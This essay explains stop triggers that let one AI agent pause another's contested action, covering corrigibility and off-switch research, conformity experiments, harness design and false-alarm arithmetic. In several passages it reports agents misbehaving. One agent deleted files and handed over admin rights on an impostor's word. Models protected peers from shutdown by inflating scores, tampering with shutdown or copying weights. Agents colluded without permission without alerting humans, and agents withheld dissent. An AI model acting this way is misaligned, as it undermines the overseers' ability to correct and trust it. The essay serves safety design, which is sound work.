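# Stop triggers that let one AI agent pause a contested action in a multi-agent system

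## What a single-agent stop trigger is

A single-agent stop trigger is one AI agent's right, in a system of cooperating agents, to pause another agent's action until a reviewer decides whether to allow or cancel it. The reviewer can be a person, a panel or an agent other than the one that raised the stop. One reason to give agents this right is speed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists among the dangers of such systems that oversight work can pile up faster than humans can intervene. A second agent in the same system can at least read about the first agent's actions as quickly as they happen.

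### Agents and the systems they form

Reid and colleagues define an AI agent as a large language model inside software that runs it in a loop. The model plans how to advance a task, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. The surrounding software, which they call the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back. Perez (2026) emphasises this division of labour in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery. When a model "sends" an email, it only produces a request, and an ordinary program that holds the email account does the sending. An action can therefore be held between the request and its execution, whatever the model goes on to produce.

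The meaning of "agent" varies. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) counts any prompt-and-response component as an agent, with or without tools, and says that the field has not settled its terms. This looser definition is enough for the agent that objects, which needs no tools beyond a way to send its objection. The agent that receives the objection must be able to act, because otherwise there would be no action to pause.

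*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) defines a multi-agent system roughly as several agents that interact while each acts with some autonomy. *MALBO* (2025), a paper on assembling teams of language-model agents, adds that no agent has a global view. Each has access only to its own state and what the others have communicated to it. The case for a stop trigger rests on this property, because one agent can have information showing that another agent's next action would be a mistake.

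### A database migration

Suppose a company gives five agents the job of moving its customer records from an old database to a new one. The planner splits the job into steps and assigns them. The coder writes the scripts that copy and convert the records, and the database agent, which holds the credentials for both databases, runs them. The tester checks that the new records match the old ones, and the auditor compares the planned steps with the company's legal obligations. This is the simplest of the settings Reid and colleagues describe, because a single organisation governs all five agents and can reach each of them.

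The plan ends with the deletion of the old table of customer records. The tester has confirmed that every row reached the new database, so the database agent has an ordinary reason to go on: a spare copy of personal data costs money and can leak. The auditor, however, has a notice from the legal department in its files. A former customer is suing, and the company must preserve the evidence as it stands. The auditor concludes that this duty covers the old table, including an edit history that the coder left out of the new one. It may be wrong. The notice could concern a different product, or the lawyers could have lifted it last week. ("Concludes" is shorthand, as "plans" is for Reid and colleagues: the auditor produces the text that a person who had reached the conclusion would produce.)

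Once the auditor objects, the deletion is a contested action, meaning a proposed or running action to which at least one agent in the system objects. Nobody has yet shown that the deletion would do harm. The system's designers choose whether a single objection is also enough to pause the action. Under an any-one rule it is, while other designs require a majority or some other threshold.

### Who stops and who decides

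Perez compares who may stop older kinds of machinery, using escalators, railways and refineries as examples. Anyone near an escalator may press the red button to stop it at once. A railway passenger may raise an alarm, but drivers and controllers validate it, because one halted train affects the trains behind it. In California's oil refineries, under a standard that followed a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant, any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

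A stop trigger combines features of the escalator and the refinery. The auditor's objection takes effect immediately, unlike a refinery worker's recommendation, but someone else makes the final decision. *AION* (2026), a multi-agent harness for analysing time series, has a similar rule. Its lower-level roles cannot dismiss blockers, completion objections or rollback requests from a review role. AION reserves this privilege for particular roles, but a stop trigger could equally belong to the tester or the coder.

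A stop trigger also needs rules for what the reviewer may do. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) distinguishes between a reviewer that may only advise, one that may reject on specified grounds, and one that may replace any decision. It notes that these rules can produce different outcomes even when the reviewer's recommendation is the same. The reviewer of a paused action decides only whether that action goes ahead. If the company's lawyer reviews the deletion and would rather move the table to an archive, she rejects the deletion. The planner then proposes archiving as a new step, to which any agent may object.

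### What a pause is not

A contested action is paused when it is not allowed to take effect and nobody has approved or rejected it. Three other arrangements resemble a pause.

A veto is an objection that ends an action for good. If the auditor held a veto, its reading of the notice would settle a legal question, and a mistaken reading would leave the company storing personal data that it had good reason to erase. If the auditor could only pause the erasure, the same mistake would cause a delay, which could do serious harm but which the reviewer could end.

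Shutdown stops the whole system. The EU's AI Act describes this kind of stop when it requires that a human overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez criticises the clause for leaving open who may press the button and on what evidence. Shutting down all five agents halfway through the migration could leave some customers in one database and some in the other. Perez compares the problem to shutting down a chemical plant, which operators have to do in a set order because an abrupt halt can cause the release they wanted to prevent. Scheduled tasks and instructions already sent also remain after an agent system is halted.

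A pause applies to only one action, so the coder and the tester can carry on with work that does not depend on it. However, Perez warns that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running at another. For example, a hold on the database agent's command does not stop a forgotten clean-up script from removing the same table.

Of the related mechanisms, the approval gate is the most likely to be confused with a stop trigger, because agent frameworks already include it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) describes a gate that halts a run before a sensitive action and waits for a person. Designers choose the sensitive actions beforehand, and the gate halts the run every time, whether or not anyone has a doubt. A stop trigger pauses an action only when an agent objects. It can therefore catch an action that no designer thought to list, and reviewers don't have to approve routine deletions that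 nobody minds. It gives no protection when no agent objects, so a company might sensibly put a gate on the few actions it always wants a person to see and rely on the trigger for the rest.

### The five steps of a pause

1. Proposal. The database agent asks to run the command that deletes the old table. Until the harness passes the command on, it is only a request, and the other agents have a chance to examine it. That chance is worth little if the request reads "final clean-up" and the deletion sits deep inside a script. An auditor that cannot tell what the step does will not object to it. The result is a miss: a harmful action that no agent paused.

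2. Objection. The auditor raises a stop, names the command and cites the preservation notice. Any system of stopping, Perez argues, must settle what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts. Both questions arise at once here, since the tester's clean report and the auditor's notice are evidence about different things. The risk at this point is a false alarm, a pause of an action that was in fact acceptable. If the lawyers really did lift the notice last week, this is one.

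3. Hold. The system must now keep the deletion short of its commit point, the moment after which the agent or tool that caused an outside effect can no longer call it back. An email passes that point when the program hands it off for delivery. Khan sets the standard that nothing under the pause may take effect before the decision, however long the decision takes. The failure to fear is that the table disappears anyway, and Khan found that approval gates in widely used frameworks do let some actions through. An agent's assurance that it has stopped proves little. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), a study that sends halt signals to agents in the middle of a task, scores separately whether the agent acknowledged the halt and whether it issued no further commands.

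4. Review. The reviewer receives the proposed command, the objection and, ideally, everything that either agent relied on. A reviewer who sees the tester's report but never the legal notice will probably approve the deletion, and will have decided the case on less than the two agents knew between them.

5. Release or cancellation. An approved deletion runs, and a rejected one never does. If no decision comes in time, an expiry default applies: the system cancels the action, lets it proceed or passes it to another reviewer. What can still go wrong is that events in the database fail to match the decision. Khan requires that an action take effect at most once after a pause, because some frameworks resume by running the interrupted step again from its start. Deleting a table twice sounds harmless until the coder has, in the meantime, built a new table under the old name.

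### Corrigibility, the off-switch and interruptibility

Years before language-model agents ran databases, researchers began studying whether an agent like the database agent would allow itself to be paused this way. Three ideas from that work are relevant here.

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to tolerate or assist correction and shutdown. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four requirements for such an agent: it lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, it does not deceive or manipulate them, it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it preserves the programmers' control in any new agent it creates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where three of the four authors worked, announced the paper in October 2014 as describing a new problem area (*New paper*, 2014).

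The off-switch game models when an agent gains by letting someone else decide whether it may act. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016; conference version 2017) gives a robot three options: act at once, announce the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. The robot gains by waiting when it is unsure enough about what the human wants and the human chooses well enough.

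Safe interruptibility concerns agents that learn. Such an agent may learn to avoid interruptions if they reduce its reward, or to seek them if they increase it. In their 2016 conference paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning methods that would not teach an agent to do either.

All three ideas started from a human at the switch. Programmers press the button in Soares and colleagues, the off-switch game is between a robot and a human, and a human operator with a big red button is the main case for Orseau and Armstrong. The assumption is looser than it looks, though. Orseau and Armstrong also allow an automatic trigger, for instance one that fires when a robot gets too close to a cliff, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong's employer, advertised the work as covering "human or automatic overseers". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state their main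 lesson for deference to "another actor", with a human as the example. More recently Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, has replaced the button with a shutdown request that need not come from a button at all, which is closer to what an auditor sends. (He also doubts that the existing arguments show catastrophic resistance to shutdown to be as hard to prevent as their proponents think.)

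The theorists also did not assume that whoever holds the switch is always right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyze a case with an error-prone human, and remark that a self-driving car carrying only a toddler should not offer the child an off switch. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) extends interruptibility to several agents that learn side by side, and allows for an operator who interrupts out of malice. In its example of self-driving cars, the people in the cars still do the interrupting.

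With a stop trigger, the switch is pressed by another agent that sees only part of the job and has no special claim to be right, which changes what the stopped agent can infer from a press. In the off-switch game, a press is informative because the robot works for the human and the human has some idea of what she wants. The database agent does not work for the auditor, whose press is evidence about a legal notice and is only as reliable as the auditor's reading of that notice. The main reason to defer to the auditor is therefore to get the question to a reviewer.

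Simply having agents obey instructions would be a poor substitute for a stop trigger. Perez recounts a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator privileges because a stranger told it to, after changing his display name to match the owner's. A stop trigger should let the auditor pause only one named action, and only after the system has checked that the objection came from the auditor.

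## How an agent raises a stop, and whether it will

The auditor in the migration can pause the deletion only if the system gives it a way to object and it does object. The system's designers decide who may object, on what grounds and with what evidence, and how the harness recognises a genuine objection. Experiments are needed to show whether an agent would use the trigger, and studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many language-model agents would sometimes not object.

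### Who may object, and on what grounds

If only review roles could object, as in AION, the stop trigger would belong to the auditor and perhaps the tester. But only the coder knows that it left the edit history out of the new database. It would have to tell the auditor, who would have to see why the omission mattered. If every agent may object, the coder can pause the deletion itself, but there will be more false alarms because five agents can be wrong instead of two. A compromise is to let each agent pause only actions that affect its own work. The coder could then pause the deletion of a table it had copied, but not the auditor's letter to the lawyers.

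Designers can also limit the grounds for a stop. A short list might include a legal duty, an irreversible loss, the exposure of personal data and a step outside the assigned job. Each ground gives the reviewer a specific question to answer, such as whether the legal duty exists and covers this table. But like an approval gate, the list covers only the dangers the designers foresaw. Adding "other" fixes this if the objecting agent must then explain itself more fully. Some complaints should not be grounds for a stop. If the coder merely thinks the database agent's script is slow, it can say so in the ordinary discussion.

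The evidence for a pause can be weaker than the evidence for a cancellation, because a pause doesn't decide whether the action goes ahead. The auditor should supply a document that the reviewer can open and a sentence connecting it to the deletion. It should not have to prove that the preservation notice covers the old table, which is a lawyer's job and would take far longer than the deletion. Some good objections have no document behind them. If the tester sees the number of customer records fall during a step that should only read them, for example, a line from the log ought to be enough.

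Evidence may also be confidential. The auditor can read legal files that the database agent should not see. The harness can send the evidence to the reviewer and only the reason to the database agent.

### How the system knows who is objecting

The agent that obeyed a stranger in Perez's case identified the sender by display name. A harness can identify senders more reliably because it runs each agent and can track which one produced a request. It can attach the auditor's identity to the auditor's stop messages and ignore any identity claimed in the text. A file containing the words "stop, by order of the auditor" would then not stop the deletion, even if the database agent read it.

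This is harder when the agents run on different companies' computers, because no single harness can trace where every message began. Each agent's software can then add a digital signature to its messages, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The software should keep the key out of any text the model reads, because an attacker can sometimes persuade a model to repeat that text.

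Neither method protects against an objection that an agent really raised but based on false information. If somebody puts a forged preservation notice in the auditor's files, the auditor will raise an authentic stop and cite the forgery. The reviewer can discover this only by checking the notice with the legal department.

### The stop message

For the deletion, the auditor's message could look like this:

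| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | The request to delete the old customer table, with the request number from the harness and the exact command |
| Reason | The deletion may destroy evidence that the company must keep for a lawsuit |
| Evidence | The preservation notice, with its date and file reference, and a comparison showing that the new database lacks the edit history |
| Scope | This command and any other that would delete or alter the old table |
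| Time limit | 24 hours, after which the system's expiry default applies |

The exact command and the request number let the harness detect whether the database agent later submits a different command under the same number. Reason and evidence are separate fields because the reviewer may accept one and reject the other. For example, the notice could be real but concern a different product.

A useful sixth field would have the auditor state what would make its objection wrong. Here, it would write that the lawyers may have lifted the notice since it was issued. The reviewer could then start by calling the legal department.

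### How much a stop should cover

A stop can cover anything from one command to every agent the company runs. A wider stop interrupts more harmless work, and even the widest leaves some way for the harm to happen.

| Scope | What it stops unnecessarily | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| One action: the deletion command | Later steps that wait for the deletion, such as closing the old server | The same deletion by another command |
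| One agent: the database agent | Backups and the copying of other tables | A deletion by a scheduled script, or by another agent with the same credentials |
| One workflow: the migration | Work by the coder and tester that has nothing to do with the old table | A separate storage clean-up that removes the same table |
| The whole system: all the company's agents | Customer service, billing and everything else | Scheduled tasks and instructions that agents have already sent |

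A wide stop can itself do damage. If the auditor pauses the database agent entirely, the nightly backup does not run, and a disk failure the next morning could destroy the records the auditor wanted to keep.

The stop in the auditor's message covers any change to a particular table, so its scope falls between one action and one agent. This scope fits the auditor's concern better than the other choices, but it is harder to apply because the harness has to recognise every command that would alter the table. In a database, the simplest way to apply it is to withdraw permission to change the table, which also blocks any forgotten script.

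Sometimes a narrow stop isn't enough. Suppose the auditor finds signs that the database agent is taking instructions from an intruder. Pausing only the deletion would leave the intruder free to try something else, so the auditor needs to pause the agent. Designers could allow this under stricter conditions, such as a second agent's agreement or a much shorter time limit.

### Objecting before an action or during it

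An objection is easiest to act on before the action starts, because the harness only has to hold the request. But the other agents need time to review it. If the harness waits for all of them to reply, every step has to wait for the slowest agent. If it waits for a fixed time, an agent in the middle of a long document may miss its chance to object. A harness can reduce the delay by running read-only commands immediately and holding only the others.

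Evidence against an action may arrive after the action has begun. Suppose copying the customer records takes six hours, and in the third hour the auditor finds a contract forbidding the company to store some of them in the country where the new database is. Half the records have already moved. The copying should stop at the end of the current batch so that no customer's records are split between the two databases. The auditor therefore needs to specify a stopping point in its message.

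It must also deal with the half of the records already copied. Continuing the copy would add to the breach, but reversing it would mean deleting records from the new database, which another agent could reasonably object to. The safest instruction is to leave the copied records alone until the reviewer decides.

Some long actions consist of many small ones, each with its own commit point. If the system is sending 40,000 emails and the auditor objects after 12,000, a pause can save only the remaining 28,000. (Whether an agent in the middle of a task obeys such a message is a separate problem.)

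### The andon cord and the liberum veto

Toyota and the old Polish-Lithuanian parliament both gave one person the power to stop everybody else's work, with very different results.

Any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull the andon cord to report a problem. In Toyota's traditional system, the first pull calls the team leader while the line keeps moving, although it is often described as stopping at once. A second pull keeps the line running if the leader and the worker solve the problem in time. Otherwise, the line stops at a fixed point, by the end of the current work cycle.

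This arrangement would suit the six-hour copying job. After the auditor objects, the copying continues to the end of its batch and stops there unless the reviewer has already resolved the objection. The arrangement would be useless for the deletion, which takes less than a second and has no cycle to finish. Like any short action that nobody can undo, the deletion needs an immediate hold.

The liberum veto allowed any deputy in the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth to end a session by objecting to it. His objection also cancelled the laws the session had already agreed on. The practice dates from 1652, when the deputy Władysław Siciński objected to extending a session. Between 1573 and 1763 the parliament met about 150 times, and about a third of those sessions passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. Under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one session passed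 any. Polish magnates and foreign governments had learned that they could block a reform by bribing a single deputy.

Both arrangements let any one participant call a stop, so that rule alone cannot explain the difference. The deputy did not have to give a reason, nobody could review his objection, and it destroyed weeks of agreed work on unrelated subjects. When a Toyota worker pulls the cord, the line is affected for a short time and a team leader comes to look. The comparison is imperfect because Toyota's workers and managers broadly want the same cars built, while many deputies served rival patrons. But an attacker who can mislead one agent is in much the same position as a magnate with one deputy in his pay. Giving each stop a narrow scope and a reviewer limits what the attacker can achieve.

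### Whether agents speak up against a group

Most of the evidence on whether agents would object comes from conformity experiments, which measure whether a model changes its answer when others disagree. This is related to raising a stop but easier to test. The design goes back to the 1950s, when the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer.

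Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) questions that each had one correct answer. Each model saw seven other participants agree on a wrong answer. On average, the models abandoned their own answer for the group's in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when they reasoned in writing first. People in an earlier study with a similar design conformed 32% of the time.

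Individual models differ widely, even though these averages make them look fairly independent. One small Llama model conformed in 40.8% of the trials without reasoning, while no other model exceeded 16.9%. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found an even wider range in a different task, where 8% of agents gave in with one Qwen model and 90% did with a Llama model. It also examined the models' internals and found that agents that yield can still represent their original premise, although the trace was very faint in the Llama agents. An auditor could therefore still represent the basis for an objection internally and not raise it.

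Current frontier models conform too, at least when the group's answer is plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six of them, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked each model 100 times to fill the blank in a sentence to find out which words it favoured. They then asked it to choose between words, first on its own and then after showing it a list of other participants who all preferred the word it had chosen less often.

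When that word was another of the model's own frequent answers, one participant raised its share of the answers by 22 percentage points and ten raised it by 49. For a word the model had never produced but that was close in meaning, ten participants raised the share by 30 points. A word with a very different meaning gained no share. Five participants were enough to produce most of the effect.

The 49 points probably overstate the danger, because a model that switches between two suitable words has made no mistake. The pattern is still worrying for a stop trigger. If the deletion were obviously destructive, a group would have trouble persuading the auditor otherwise. But the auditor might be nearly undecided about whether an ambiguous legal notice covers a particular table, and four confident colleagues could then sway it. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that somebody could exploit this by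 leading a model through a series of small, plausible steps.

### Whether an ally helps

In Asch's experiments, one ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. If models behaved the same way, a system could protect its auditor's independence by adding a second auditor.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) supports the idea. It placed one model among six other agents and varied how many of them agreed. Conformity rose sharply when the majority grew from five to six, leaving no dissenter among them.

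Soffer and colleagues found otherwise. They told each model that it belonged to a group, such as "Group Blue" or a family of models, and labelled the other participants the same way. A correct ally from the same group as the wrong majority made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other one, conformity rose from 16.7% without an ally to 21.4% with one. The studies used different models and tasks, so the conflict between their results is unresolved, but a second auditor is not a dependable remedy.

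Soffer and colleagues also found that models conformed less to a majority from a different model family (6.9%, against 13.3% when nobody had a label), so a company might choose an auditor from another developer. However, the models discounted outsiders without checking their answers, and an auditor that does this could also ignore a colleague who is right. Having models write out their reasoning removed most of the effects of group labels, which makes it the simpler safeguard.

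### Silence and persuasion

A lone agent in a discussion can fail by hiding its disagreement or by losing it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, built a mathematical model that separates these possibilities. It describes a team choosing between a right and a wrong answer over several rounds, and uses three quantities:

- *c*, the withholding rate, is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
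- *a*, the internalization rate, is how often an agent that does this also adopts the majority's answer privately.
- *γ*, the net correction rate, measures how strongly visible disagreement moves agents towards the right answer. It equals *ρ*(2*r* − 1), where *ρ* governs how readily agents reconsider and *r* is the chance that reconsidering leads to the right answer.

Suppose that nearly everyone starts out wrong. Each round then multiplies the small correct minority by

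Λ = 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The minority grows when Λ is greater than 1, which happens when the withholding rate is below

*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*).

With *a* = 0.5, *ρ* = 1 and *r* = 0.8, for example, *γ* is 0.6 and *c*\* is about 0.55, so the team can recover from its mistake if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

An any-one stop trigger makes the lone auditor's task much easier, because it can send the question to a reviewer by stating one objection instead of persuading the other four agents over several rounds. But if the auditor first goes along with the group and comes to share its view, it will have no objection to state. It would therefore be sensible for the harness to ask the auditor for objections before showing it the other agents' views.

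Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models by comparing what each agent told its team with its answer to a private query. In their main task, each agent held some of the clues, and the team had to combine them to find the answer. Telling agents to answer honestly lowered the withholding rate, and telling them to value cohesion raised it. The kind of evidence mattered about as much as the instruction. Agents withheld least on a benchmark where each private clue ruled out an option, and most on one where the private clues were mainly neutral. The auditor's legal notice is closer to a clue that rules out an option, so the auditor may be less likely to withhold it.

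Models that reason before answering withheld less than the others, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and stayed above the critical rate under every instruction. This seems to conflict with the results of Soffer and colleagues, whose models conformed half as often when they reasoned. But Soffer and colleagues measured a single answer, while Mansuri and colleagues followed agents through repeated discussion. Reasoning may help an agent resist a wrong answer at first but make it easier to persuade later.

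The reasoning models also tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it. An auditor that did the same would send the reviewer a one-sided message, which is a good reason to require the field that states what would make the objection wrong.

An auditor told to trust its own judgement might keep insisting on its objection after the coder has shown that the edit history is safe. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measured how often models keep a right answer when others are wrong and how often they accept a right answer after making a mistake. Instructions to favour their own answer made models reject good and bad corrections alike.

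A team's structure may also affect whether an agent raises a stop. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) counted words associated with protective behaviour in agents' messages. The count was lowest in teams with a coordinating agent that the others could not see, and highest in teams of equals. Counting words is a crude measure, but the result is a reason to let the auditor see who planned the deletion.

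### From disagreement to action

An agent can recognise a problem and refuse to contribute to it, yet do nothing to stop it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports this pattern in agents trained on collective rewards, which reinforced behaviour that benefited the group. In its safety tests, agents continued to refuse to join an attack even when planted agents kept pressing them. But the share of runs in which any agent reported to the evaluations team fell from 77% early in training to 20% and eventually to zero, although agents still considered reporting in at least 70% of runs. Raising a stop is more like reporting than refusing, because the agent has to act on something another agent is doing. Training a team only on its shared results could therefore make its agents less likely to raise a stop, even if each continued to behave well in its own work.

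Agents also did little outside reporting in a real incident in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that OpenAI agents working together without permission had invented HOLD, VETO and STOP conventions. These sometimes broke down, as when one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto. Another agent refused to take part at all. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

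### Protecting a colleague

An agent might also stay silent to protect the agent it should be stopping. Researchers call a related behaviour peer-preservation. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang describes it as models protecting other models from shutdown by inflating their scores, tampering with the shutdown mechanism or copying their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) elsewhere.

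Potter and colleagues reported the behaviour in 2026. In their experiments, a model had to grade another agent or manage the server that held that agent's weights, and doing the task honestly would lead to the other agent's shutdown. The model also had a record of how well the two had worked together. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, repeated the main tests on five models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. It confirmed that models protected their peers and generally did so more when the relationship had been good. It did not confirm the size of the effect, because the results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points.

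The replication then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose his job after a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as the AI, which counts against the idea that models favor other AIs. They may instead avoid harming anyone they have worked with.

These experiments concern permanent shutdown, and a pause is a much smaller step for the objecting agent to take. The auditor would only delay one command, and the database agent would carry on with its other work. But if the company replaces any agent that receives five stops, the auditor's fifth objection would in effect shut the database agent down, and peer-preservation would become directly relevant. The company could avoid this by leaving stops out of its performance reviews, but it would then be ignoring one of the clearest signs that an agent is unreliable.

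## False alarms and missed alarms when any one agent can stop the work

If agents do object when they notice a problem, whether more objectors are worth the extra false alarms depends on how much harm a missed problem would cause, whether the agents see the same evidence, and how often they make the same mistakes.

### One objection or three

An agent's false-alarm rate, *f*, is the chance that it objects to a harmless action, and its miss rate, *m*, is the chance that it fails to object to a harmful one. For now, we assume that *n* agents check every action and err independently, so one agent's mistake gives no information about another's.

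Under an any-one rule, a harmless action goes through without a pause only if all *n* agents stay silent. This has probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the system's false-alarm rate is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

A harmful action goes through only if every agent misses it, so the system's miss rate is *m*ⁿ.

In an illustrative system, five agents each have a false-alarm rate of 2% and a miss rate of 30%. The any-one rule pauses 9.6% of harmless actions and misses 0.24% of harmful ones. A majority rule requires three agents to object, so it pauses only about 0.008% of harmless actions. But it misses 16.3% of harmful ones, because three misses are now enough to let a harmful action through.

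Harmful actions are usually rare, so a small false-alarm rate can still mean a lot of false alarms. The table shows what happens if the agents check 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful.

| Objections needed | False pauses | Misses | Share of pauses that hold a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,598 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 2 | 384 | 3.1 | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 16.3 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 47.2 | Over 99% |
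| 5 | Almost 0 | 83.2 | Over 99% |

Compared with the majority rule, the any-one rule prevents about 16 misses and causes about 9,590 more false pauses. It is therefore better only if a miss does more harm than about 600 false pauses. Losing the evidence in a lawsuit might be that harmful, but a badly formatted report would not be.

The any-one rule looks worse when compared with a rule that requires two objections. It prevents fewer than three additional misses and causes about 9,200 additional false pauses, so it is justified only if a miss does at least as much harm as about 3,250 false pauses. Adding agents doesn't help, because five already catch nearly every harmful action, and twenty with the same error rates would pause a third of all harmless ones.

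### When only one agent can see the harm

These numbers are based on the assumption that every agent is equally likely to notice the harm. But in the database migration, only the auditor has the preservation notice, so the other agents have no more reason to object to the deletion than to any harmless action.

Suppose that for each of the 100 harmful actions, one agent has the relevant evidence and objects 70% of the time, while the other four object at their usual false-alarm rate of 2%. The any-one rule now misses about 28 of the 100, the two-objection rule misses about 94, and the majority rule misses nearly all of them. The any-one rule is then better than either alternative if one miss is worse than about 140 false pauses.

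*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a case in which a radiology agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, while cardiology and internal medicine agents described them as normal. The agent that combined their answers acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant but chose the majority's answer.

A designer could let one objection pause the action if the objecting agent cites evidence that the others haven't seen, but require two if all the agents have read the same material.

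### Shared blind spots

Independence is also a poor assumption for language models, because many of them have similar training data. In the extreme case, five copies of one model that always make the same mistakes have the same 2% false-alarm rate and 30% miss rate as one copy, however many objections the system requires.

Real models fall between perfect copies and independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The study compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

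Kohli summarises this with an effective number of judges,

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39 for his models, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. As *n* grows, *n*ₑ approaches 1/*ρ*, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

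Two other studies found the same problem. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product data for online shops, 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The errors of two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. Using different models therefore reduces shared error, but much of it remains.

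The effective number describes how much information a panel's votes contain, but the any-one rule's miss rate depends on how often every agent misses the same harmful action. Suppose that all five agents miss the same 10% of harmful actions and err independently on the rest. If each agent still misses 30% overall, the correlation between two agents' misses is about 0.26, near the low end of what these studies measured. Compared with fully independent errors, the any-one rule's miss rate rises from 0.24% to 10%, while the majority rule's barely changes, from 16.3% to 16.9%.

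The any-one rule now prevents about 7 more misses in 100 than the majority rule does, down from 16. If false alarms are equally correlated, the any-one rule causes about 7,700 false pauses, while the majority rule causes about 530. A miss would then have to be about 1,050 times as harmful as a false pause for the any-one rule to be worthwhile, up from 600 times.

### Objections that spread

Agents can also make the same mistake because they have read the same message. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026), six small open-weight models judged whether texts were safe. Individually, they wrongly flagged an average of 36.4% of harmless texts. A majority vote reduced this to 21.6%, but would have reduced it to 8.6% if the models' errors had been independent.

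Hu and Qu then asked the models again after showing them a message in which six invented participants gave the wrong answer. The majority flagged every harmless text, and the average model's false-alarm rate rose to 87.5%. Part of the increase came from asking again with other participants present, since the rate still rose to 56.5% when the six participants abstained.

The models accepted about 75% of the messages that pushed them towards "unsafe" but 17% of those that pushed them towards "safe". These numbers may not apply to a current system, because the models were older and had at most 32 billion parameters, and the commercial models that Hu and Qu tested varied widely.

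Under an any-one rule, the first objection pauses the action. Later objections don't affect the pause, but they could mislead the reviewer. If the auditor objects and four other agents object after reading its message, the five objections are much weaker evidence than five made independently. The harness should therefore record what each agent had read before it objected.

A statistical check can catch some errors that no agent objects to because they all share a blind spot. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) tested one such check on agents that answered multiple-choice questions after a debate. The check keeps every answer that earlier data cannot rule out and refers the question to a human if more than one remains. It flagged 81.9% of the cases where all the agents agreed on a wrong answer, but also 31.9% of those where they agreed on the right one.

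### How sure an agent should be before it objects

An agent seldom knows whether an action is harmful, so it needs to decide how much suspicion is enough. Let *p* be the probability that the action is harmful, *C* the cost of needlessly pausing a good action and *L* the loss averted by stopping a harmful one. An objection saves *L* with probability *p* and wastes *C* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

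*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

For example, suppose a pause costs the company $200 in delay and lawyers' time, and stopping a harmful deletion saves it $50,000. The auditor should object if the probability that the deletion is harmful is above about 0.4%, so it should object even if it is 99% sure that the deletion is fine. If stopping a harmful deletion would save only $500, the threshold rises to 29%.

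Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* gives similar advice without the formula. It recommends stricter monitoring when the stakes are high or an action is hard to reverse, such as deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It also warns that badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm people or miss serious failures.

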